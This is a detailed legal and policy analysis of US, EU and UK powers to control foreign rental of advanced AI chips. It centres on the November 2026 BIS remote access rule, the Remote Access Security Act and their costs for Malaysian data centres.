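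The ruling's consequence for broad rules is less certain. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so this part of the opinion is not binding. Still, a challenger would cite it against an emergency rule that covered domestic training runs or made every provider collect identity documents from all its customers, including Americans. A ban on renting large clusters to named foreign companies would be much safer from such a challenge.

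The case also gives some idea of how long an unlawful measure can last. Importers first sued in April 2025 and kept paying the tariffs until the ruling ten months later. A cloud provider might similarly have to turn customers away for most of a year, even if it expected to win in court.

### Why export-control law follows the chip

After the previous export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the export regulations in force by renewing an emergency under IEEPA. Congress took seventeen years to replace that emergency basis with a permanent statute, ECRA, which it passed as part of the defence act for 2019. Congress can therefore make such a change without rewriting the regulations.

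The statute authorises controls on the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. An AI chip is an item, but an hour of computing is a service. In advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, BIS found that letting a customer use machines or software remotely did not count as exporting them.

Access can count as an export when the thing accessed is information. Latham & Watkins explains that, under a 2016 rule, a company can store properly encrypted technology on a foreign server without exporting it, but giving a foreigner the password or decryption key counts as an export. BIS can't easily extend this rule to rented chips, because logging in to a chip doesn't reveal how to make it, as unlocking its design files would.

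ECRA has two provisions that reach further. The first covers support by American citizens and companies for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, even if nothing is exported. BIS used related rules in its 2025 guidance on AI training. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the guidance warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence because it could enable such uses in China and other arms-embargoed countries. But the government has to connect the customer to weapons or military intelligence, which is hard when the company trains a general chatbot.

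The other provision defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A chip can therefore count as transferred without moving. The remote access rule combines this provision with the ordinary power to license exports. It requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing large amounts of compute to the restricted companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if a data centre starts providing such access later, whoever holds the chips by then.

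This is a strong legal basis for chips that have not yet been sold, because the government has always been able to ask what a buyer will do with an export and refuse a licence if it dislikes the answer. It is weaker for chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years, especially if the owner bought them to rent out. The owner could argue that renting was always the end use and that a new tenant doesn't change it. BIS could reply that the tenant is a new end user. No court has decided between these readings, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

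ECRA reaches foreign companies better than IEEPA does because US jurisdiction stays with the item. A chip of American origin in Jakarta remains subject to US control even if Indonesians own it, as do many foreign-made chips produced with American technology. ECRA is weaker inside the United States, where installing a chip in a data centre is not an export.

### How hard an export rule is to challenge

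When a US agency makes an ordinary regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a draft, consider public comments and usually wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. Companies can then ask a court to strike the regulation down as arbitrary or contrary to law. ECRA exempts most of what BIS does from these requirements and from the usual court review.

BIS can therefore put a rule into force before taking comments, as it did with the remote access rule. A company can still argue that a rule is unconstitutional or that BIS has plainly gone beyond the statute, and the company gets a hearing if BIS tries to fine it. But a judge has little scope to intervene merely because they think the reasoning is poor or the evidence is weak.

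The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its own rules just as easily. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, closing an obvious gap that also matters for cloud rental. About six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, unless the suspension is extended. In April 2026 it used a Federal Register notice to replace a deadline in its rules for chip foundries, four days before that deadline.

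An ECRA rule is thus quite safe from lawsuits but very exposed to changes in policy. So a provider with a five-year contract may prefer to wait out a control that could disappear in the next round of trade talks, particularly if ending the contract would mean refunding a large deposit.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS can act faster still by writing to one company. Its regulations allow it to tell the company that a particular transaction needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or impose the same requirement on competitors.

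In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the models' forced withdrawal to 12 June and their return to 1 July. A statute or published rule could not have taken them off the world market so quickly.

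The letter's legal basis was weak. It relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users, although it applied to all foreign nationals. It also set no technical threshold and did not specify which part of a model it covered. According to IAPS, the letter referred to sending or taking the models out of the United States "in any manner". Outsiders could not tell whether that included answering a foreign user's question from a server in Virginia, even though the model itself stays in the United States.

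Anthropic stopped all access to the models, and IAPS infers that the company read the letter as covering remote use. Its compliance is weak evidence that the government was right about the law, because a company that ignores such a letter risks criminal charges and will normally obey it before disputing it. The government ended the restriction after nineteen days, before any court had considered it.

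For cloud compute, the case suggests that BIS could quickly stop one provider from serving one dangerous customer, if it had evidence about that customer. The same method would work badly as a general policy. Other developers had no rule for deciding which models they could offer abroad, and other cloud providers would likewise not know which customers to refuse. A letter based on a doubtful reading of ECRA also invites a lawsuit that could settle the question against the government.

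### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of these doubts by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026.

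The bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026) for 12 January, defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds remote access alongside exports and transfers throughout ECRA, so BIS could require licences for it and punish violations with existing penalties.

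This would avoid the argument over whether a new tenant is a new end user. It would also let BIS regulate the use of American data centres, because every item in the United States is under US jurisdiction. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Virginia would be a foreign person using them from elsewhere. A Chinese group could still try to rent through an American subsidiary, because ECRA does not treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person. BIS would then have to show that the parent was using the chips.

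The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This wording is probably less harsh on providers who make honest mistakes than it looks, because civil penalties under the export regulations generally require no proof of fault and, by its own terms, the bill does not lower the standard for criminal cases. But the wording is poorly drafted, because it doesn't specify whether the customer's or the provider's negligence matters.

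BIS would still have to write the controls and keep two congressional committees informed of its plans. The bill permits action but does not require it, although Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said during the debate that it "demands that the administration act". The advocacy group FDD Action argues that closing the gap requires know-your-customer controls at cloud providers. The bill it endorses in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would impose them only if BIS wrote them into a rule. The statute would make the power durable, but each control would be as easy to withdraw as before.

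### The House and Senate texts

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a considerably narrower companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. IAPS compares the two bills and proposes a middle course.

| | House, H.R. 2683 | Senate, S. 3519 | IAPS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List | Same as the Senate |
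| Users | Any foreign person | Persons tied to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Not part of its suggested change |
| Services | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure only | Rented infrastructure and managed platforms |

The Commerce Control List names products that BIS considers sensitive, including advanced AI chips. The House version would also allow control of unlisted products if the Secretary found a serious risk. Latham & Watkins notes that the Senate text gives examples of dangerous uses, such as training models that could help someone design weapons of mass destruction, conduct offensive cyber operations or carry out surveillance that undermines human rights.

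In the House debate, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who co-sponsored the bill, confused the two versions. He told colleagues that the House bill covered only "foreign persons of concern" from a short list of countries, and his examples closely matched those in the Senate bill. The House text contains no such list, so members who relied on his description voted for a much wider power than he had described.

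The main criticism of the Senate text concerns its definition of a cloud service, which covers only infrastructure as a service, where the customer rents machines and installs its own software. The bill leaves out the other two kinds that the US standards agency NIST distinguishes. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines and the customer supplies its code and data. Software as a service is a finished application, such as a chatbot on a website.

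IAPS points out that a company can train a model on a managed platform just as it can on bare machines. A law that left out platforms would be easy to evade, since a provider could add a thin layer of management software to a cluster and sell it as a platform. IAPS therefore recommends covering platforms and any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. This seems clearly right for a law about compute, because the customer's access to the chips matters more than the form of the contract.

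Whether to include software as a service is a harder choice. If the statute covered it, as the House text appears to, BIS could decide which foreigners may use American AI models, and an order like the one Anthropic received would have a much firmer legal basis. IAPS does not rule this out, and suggests that Congress could use the statute to state what BIS may and may not do, so that the government relies less on powers designed for other purposes. But Congress would then be settling a large question about access to AI in a bill that its sponsors presented as a way to stop the rental of chips.

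### The case against the bill

Nobody spoke against the bill on the House floor, though 22 members voted no. Its supporters used a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, prevents amendments and requires a two-thirds majority.

The strongest objections concern breadth. Latham & Watkins observe that the House bill would allow BIS to regulate remote access to many technologies besides AI chips. IAPS warns that too broad a text could give the executive "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". A foreign engineer who uses American design software through a browser might need a licence if a future Secretary determined that such use posed a serious risk. Supporters can reply that requiring this determination protects ordinary users, and Baker McKenzie read the requirement as a sign that some cloud services may escape control. But the determination is the Secretary's to make, and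 ECRA's exemption from normal court review would make it hard to challenge.

Others object to the effect on industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to leave chip export controls out of the defence bill, arguing that they would harm American AI chip companies. His argument is about export controls in general, and how strongly it applies to remote access depends on whether foreign customers can find equally good chips elsewhere.

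The bill would still be useful even though BIS issued the remote access rule under existing law. That rule does not cover data centres in the United States, and BIS's claim to authority over chips already abroad is open to challenge. If a court rejected that claim, Congress would have to start again while Chinese companies kept renting chips. The narrower Senate text with IAPS's amendment would solve this problem and answer most of the complaints about breadth.

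### The annual defence bill

After the House vote, Baker McKenzie thought the bill was not politically important enough to get ordinary Senate floor time, but that it might pass by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It did not pass that way, and its supporters' best chance of a statute in 2026 became the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

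In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three other chip measures to that bill: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over advanced chip exports; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

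The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, but the defence bill text that House leaders released on 8 December covers the same subject. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips and would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. On 9 December both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

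A statutory obligation to require licences would go further than the Remote Access Security Act, which leaves the decision to BIS. An administration could not drop the requirement in trade talks without asking Congress to change the law, although it could still grant licences generously. The obligation would also strengthen the government's case in court, because Congress would be unlikely to order Commerce to license something the department had no power to control. The extent of that power would depend on the bill's wording, including whether it defined remote access and applied ECRA's penalties to it.

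A defence bill passes quickly because members will rarely vote against the whole bill over one part they dislike. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes a water-resources act and a forestry act, so few members will have studied a provision on rented chips. If the bill fails or loses that provision, supporters will have until this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 to pass H.R. 2683 or S. 3519. After that, they would have to introduce a new bill.

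### Legal bases in the EU and the UK

European governments would face a similar choice. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, including electronic transfers, and some technical assistance. It is as poorly suited as ECRA to controlling processor rental. National licensing authorities could stretch its provisions on military use in arms-embargoed countries to cover rentals, but they might reach different conclusions, and a customer could then rent in the most lenient member state.

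Sanctions are a clearer basis for cutting off particular customers. The EU restricted the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government in its October 2025 sanctions package. A comparable measure against Chinese companies would need the agreement of every member state, so it would be far harder politically than legally.

The EU would need ordinary legislation to require all cloud providers to identify large customers and report their compute. The likely legal basis is the power to harmonise the internal market, on which the AI Act mainly rests. The Commission proposed that act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, so a new law on cloud reporting could easily take three years.

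British ministers could act faster. The Export Control Act 2002 lets them control goods, technology transfers and technical assistance by order, but it is again unclear whether these powers cover rented compute. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 is more suitable because it covers services and lets regulations take effect before Parliament approves them. A general reporting duty would probably need a new act.

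The EU and the UK have no equivalent to the US claim over chips already abroad. Their measures could bind cloud providers on their territory and their own companies elsewhere, but the local owners of a data centre in Malaysia with American chips would have little reason to comply.

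## The US remote access rule of November 2026

The remote access rule relies on the US claim of jurisdiction over chips in other countries. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but most of its provisions on renting are in one new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s, to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5.

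Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows the agency's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. BIS did not redefine renting access to a chip as exporting it. The licence still covers moving a chip or changing its use, and the seller or the data centre has to apply for it rather than the customer who logs in.

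The new part of the restrictions concerns data centres outside arms-embargoed countries that serve companies from those countries. It applies equally to a data centre in Norway and one in Malaysia if each has a large customer from Beijing. Johnson describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, but US law already restricted sales to data centres there.

BIS will review license applications case by case rather than ban remote access outright, so the amount of compute Chinese companies lose will depend on its decisions, which it normally keeps confidential.

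The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "SI", for super intelligence, in this rule where earlier rules had "AI". BIS explains in a footnote that it is following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term doesn't narrow the rule. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip of the controlled kinds, and BIS does not have to show that anyone is building a superintelligent system with it.

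### Knowledge, indirect access and later changes

As in BIS's 2009 opinion, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided finding out. Ignorance therefore gives little protection to a server maker that sells 2,000 chips to a new Malaysian firm without asking who will use them.

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even partly or through other companies. This check is wider than the licence requirement, because a company with a small Chinese shareholder usually has its ultimate parent elsewhere. The rule also covers indirect access and compute supplied to or "for" a covered company. A data centre would have to count chips that it rents to a Singapore reseller with a client in Shanghai,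 and probably also chips that a contractor uses to train a model for that client.

Morrison Foerster notes that whether a supplier breaks the rule depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. A server maker that sells in good faith does not break the rule if the buyer takes on a Chinese tenant a year later, but the buyer may, because the control also applies to later changes in the chips' use.

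Section 744.24 also has no exemption for products with little American content. Export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than a small share of its value, usually 25%. Under Section 744.24, if a factory in Taiwan builds a US-origin chip into a server, the chip stays controlled no matter how small its share of the server's price.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which work as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the sites could be in different countries. Two buildings that share an owner and a billing system but run separate jobs are probably not linked.

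### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

However, recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips. ByteDance has some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains leading language models. If a data centre rented 5,000 H100s to ByteDance, which used them all to rank videos, the exception would apply. If ByteDance then moved 1,000 of them to a language model, the data centre would be over the limit, even if the contract and the building stayed the same.

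A provider that relies on the exception should therefore limit the use in the contract and have a way to check that the customer complies. Billing records would not show a switch from one type of model to another. Keeping recommender work on a separate cluster would make the check easier, but customers often prefer to move chips between jobs as demand changes.

### What counts towards the limit

The limit applies to the compute that covered companies can use, regardless of how much the data centre has in total. The operator of a data centre with 20,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese developer without reaching the limit.

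BIS's wording and the law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether covered companies share one limit or have one each. A shared limit is the better reading. The rule tests a data centre by what it supplies to a class of companies, and in American law a singular noun such as "entity" ordinarily includes the plural. Separate limits would also defeat the rule's purpose by letting one building serve many covered customers. Morrison Foerster's advice to consider separating the compute for covered customers as a group also fits a shared limit.

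A provider should therefore count all its covered customers together. If BIS tried to fine a provider that had not done this, the provider could argue for separate limits, and that argument might have some chance of succeeding.

The rule does not reach data centres inside the United States, though its wording about location is also confusing. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its description of the control refers to data centres "wherever located", which seems to include the United States. However, a supplier needs the licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A company that buys chips in Texas and rents them out from Virginia does none of these, even if all its customers are Chinese.

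Linked sites may be an exception. If a provider runs one cluster across Virginia and Norway, the Norwegian chips need a licence once the linked sites together exceed the limit. The definition Morrison Foerster describes does not exclude American sites, so the chips in Virginia might count towards the total even though they need no licence themselves.

### Existing services and the 90-day deadline

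Some data centres were already supplying covered companies above the limit when BIS published the rule. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

A data centre must have received its licence by that date, not just applied for it. Under a 1995 executive order, the agencies that review export licences may take up to 90 days to decide, so a data centre that applied in December could miss the deadline even if the agencies decided on time.

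Johnson reports that companies with pending chip sales also have 90 days, but Morrison Foerster describes a separate clause that gives goods in transit 30 days if they meet certain conditions. A supplier with a signed contract but no goods in transit should not count on either period.

BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals to covered companies were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". American courts are reluctant to let an agency punish a company for doing what the agency's own advice allowed, and BIS's 2009 opinion allowed these rentals. Courts also presume that an agency cannot make retroactive rules without clear permission from Congress. BIS may have had this weakness in mind when it chose to penalise data centres that miss the deadline by threatening their future supply of chips rather than fining them for past service.

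BIS has a better case against service that continues after the deadline, because the provider will have had notice. Some earlier rentals may also have broken older rules, such as those on support for weapons programmes and military intelligence, which BIS linked to AI training in May 2025. The threat may work whether or not BIS would win in court, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon struggle to keep its customers.

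### The separate requirement for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips, so a Malaysian university needs a licence even for a server that only its own students will use.

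Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the shipments are reported. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the exporter, or whoever makes the transfer, has to file them.

The exemption covers only the country requirement. ChinaTalk's list of Chinese rentals abroad includes a large cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle. As an American company, Oracle could bring more chips to Johor without a country licence. But if it gave ByteDance more than 12 million TPP for work other than recommendations, it would need a remote access licence, just as a Malaysian company would.

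The two requirements combine as follows. The examples assume that no customer is a recommender system and that no other export restriction applies.

| Data centre | Customer | Country licence? | Remote access licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-owned, in Germany | German carmaker, 1,000 H100s | No | No |
| German-owned, in Germany | Chinese AI developer, 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank, 100 H100s | Yes | No |
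| US-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer, 1,000 H100s | No, if the exporter reports | Yes |
| US-owned, in Virginia | Chinese AI developer, 1,000 H100s | No | No |

The last row shows the rule's weakest point. Chinese customers have an incentive to move to American data centres, an incentive Tan warned of.

BIS also warns that it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. It says it may also blacklist foreign persons who take part in evasion. These measures depend on later decisions, so the warning adds no duties for now.

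A Chinese company that can't rent enough chips might design its own and pay a factory abroad to make them. Factories already must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives designers in countries subject to a chip licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### One provider's decision

Meranti Cloud is an invented Malaysian company with 6,000 H100s in two linked data centres in Johor. On 19 November 2026 it has four large customers.

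| Customer | Location of ultimate parent | Work | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer registered in Singapore | Shanghai | Training a language model | 400 |
| Game studio | Hong Kong | Running AI characters | 300 |
| Online shop | Hangzhou | Product recommendations | 500 |
| Carmaker | Japan | Simulation | 1,000 |

Meranti first checks who owns each customer. The developer's contract gives a Singapore address, but the company register shows a parent in Shanghai, so the developer counts as Chinese. The studio does too, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The carmaker does not count as Chinese.

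The studio only runs finished models, but the BIS control covers running models as well as training them, so its chips count. The shop's 500 chips qualify for the recommender exception if they do nothing else. That leaves 700 H100s, or about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the shop's chips counted too, the total would be about 19 million and Meranti would need a licence, so its compliance depends on evidence about the shop's software.

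The developer and the studio use different buildings, but the buildings are linked, so Meranti has to add their chips together. Meranti was under the limit when BIS published the rule, so it can continue without a licence. If the developer had already had 600 chips, the total would have been about 14.2 million TPP, and Meranti would have needed a licence by 17 February.

In January the developer asks for 200 more chips. Meranti already owns them and none will leave the building, but reassigning them to the developer would bring the total to 900 H100s and change their use to one that needs a licence. Meranti must obtain the licence before it connects them. Without one, it can offer only 58 more chips.

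Meranti could also separate the two buildings. The developer would have 600 H100s in one, about 9.5 million TPP, and the studio would have 300 in the other, so each building would be under the limit. This would be lawful if the buildings really stopped sharing work and data. But covered companies would have 200 more chips than before, and no official would have reviewed the change.

Finally, Meranti wants to buy another 1,000 chips for the carmaker. Because Meranti is a Malaysian company in Malaysia, its supplier needs a country licence even though the customer is Japanese. BIS can use that application to ask about Meranti's other customers. If an American company owned Meranti, the supplier would only have to report the sale, and BIS would not have that opportunity.

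### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has issued ambitious chip rules before without applying them. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the remote access rule rescinds. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule's restrictions depended on how risky the US government considered each country. It let close allies buy chips almost freely, set quotas for most other countries, and kept arms-embargoed countries cut off. It addressed chip rental mainly by limiting where large numbers of chips could go.

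It had two other main parts, which Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes. One controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The other let approved companies from allied countries build data centres abroad without a licence for every shipment.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised to rescind and replace it. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a new rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the old one, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said that this rule was meant to provide a more streamlined way to deploy American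 AI technology abroad. The rule it issued in November 2026 also imposes new restrictions.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress can reject it.

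Commerce replied that it had only announced the start of a process and its own enforcement priorities. GAO accepted the first point in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), its decision of 12 May, finding that the planned rescission was not yet final and needed no review. But it found that the instruction not to enforce was final, because it applied to every company and no further step was due. GAO concluded that the instruction was therefore a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

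The decision changed little in practice because, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. The law firm Pillsbury was more worried about companies that had relied on the announcement, because the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in theory pursue a shipment from that period. The rescission removes that risk for new exports. Prosecution over an old one seems very unlikely, since the company could reply that BIS had publicly told it the rule did not apply.

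The episode shows that BIS could stop enforcing the remote access rule through a press release, and that nobody could make it resume even if GAO objected again. Congress could also reject the rule under the same Act, but that is unlikely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

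### The guidance of May 2026

BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also left some companies unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operated elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide system.

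In May 2026 BIS said it had not. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary of the guidance, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a supplier still needed a licence to sell to such a company in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, and could not rely on the buyer's location alone.

This left renting as the obvious alternative, and the guidance referred to "bona fide operators" of rental services. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* advised these operators to recheck their obligations whenever they took on clients, added capacity or changed what they offered. Six months later, the remote access rule meant that taking on clients or adding capacity could require a licence.

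The rule returns the rest of the system roughly to where it was before 2025. It removes model weights from the list of controlled items and replaces the worldwide licence requirement with the earlier requirements for a narrower group of countries, which includes Vietnam and several Gulf states. BIS kept one part of the AI Diffusion Rule that matters for renting, which extended the US government's claim of authority over foreign-made chips to chips going anywhere in the world. The government claims this authority over most Nvidia chips, which are made in Taiwan, because the factories use American technology.

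### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule is a closer guide to how trade talks might affect the remote access rule. It extended BIS's blacklist restrictions to any company in which blacklisted firms own at least 50%.

In November 2025 BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) described the extension as part of the same truce. On the day the first suspension was due to end, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked that decision to the latest round of talks.

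The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods. A subsidiary of a Chinese company already needs a licence for advanced chips because its parent is headquartered in China, whether or not the parent is on the blacklist. But the blacklist covers nearly all American technology, including ordinary servers and networking equipment. When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex on 23 November 2026, the restrictions did not automatically extend to companies those two own. They will from 10 January if BIS lets the suspension end.

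| Rule | Issued | What BIS did next | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it | No longer in the regulations, apart from a few provisions |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended it in November 2025 | Suspension runs to 10 January 2027 |
| Remote access rule | November 2026 | Opened it to comments until 19 January 2027 | In force |

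### How long the rule may last

All three were interim final rules, and companies' comments may not lead to quick changes. BIS had still not considered the comments on the affiliates rule when it extended the rule's suspension, more than a year after issuing the rule. It said it would consider them in later rulemaking. In the meantime, a provider that wants to know whether its customers share one limit may have to ask BIS for individual advice.

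The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

This probably does not make the rule unlawful. ECRA gives the powers to the president, who acts mainly through the Commerce Department. A challenger could argue that other people did the work and Commerce was the issuer in name only, but Commerce did formally issue the rule, and the president may direct what it does.

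The practical effects are more worrying. BIS officials have to decide licence applications and answer questions about text they did not draft, including the unclear parts on customers and linked sites. The Treasury, which wrote the restrictions, also led the US side in the 2025 trade talks with China, so it may later have to decide whether to give them up in negotiations.

Some evidence points against an early retreat. BIS put the remote access rule on display only eleven days after filing an extension of the affiliates rule's suspension, so the truce did not stop the US government from adding a major restriction. If Congress passes the licence requirement in the defence bill, a retreat would be even harder.

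The headquarters requirement of 2023 is also a more encouraging precedent than the other two rules. It has lasted three years and a change of administration, and BIS confirmed it even while declining to enforce the rule that had absorbed it. The remote access rule uses the same ownership test, so that test is likely to last. The 12 million TPP limit, the list of five countries and the claims about earlier rentals are new, and BIS could change any of them without abandoning the policy.

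## Costs for host countries, cloud companies and relations with China

The remote access rule began to cost host countries money before BIS published it, because lenders in South-East Asia already expected tighter controls. The cost is hard to measure because a scandal broke in the same weeks. Garekar dates the scandal to 8 November 2026, when news broke of Jensen Huang's personal ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days later, though the company soon came under pressure to bring him back. BIS released the rule on 16 November and blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. A bank that stopped lending to a data centre in Johor that month could have been reacting to any of these events.

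### Malaysia

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion (ringgit) of data-centre investment in 2021, or 0.4% of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2%, for the first nine months.

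These figures imply approvals of about RM28 billion in the third quarter, down from an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. One large project can change a quarter's total, but approvals seem to have slowed well before the rule, so a weak fourth quarter would be poor evidence against the rule.

Most of the data centre capacity Malaysia has approved does not exist yet. The 117 approved projects could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, about seventeen times the 1,400 megawatts that Teoh gives as current capacity. Industry sources can only estimate how much of the current capacity serves the Chinese market, because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. They put it at about half. Some of the work for that market is online shopping and social media, which may qualify for the rule's exception for recommender systems.

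Even before the US licence requirement, Nvidia let its cloud partners do no more than 49% of their business with Chinese customers. Under that limit alone, a partner with 10,000 H100s in one data centre could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese AI developers. It now needs a US licence to supply more than about 758.

Bankers told Teoh on 13 November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from the US government. The rule came out three days later, but they still can't know how generously BIS will grant licences. A data centre without chips has nothing to rent out, so lenders may wait for the first licensing decisions.

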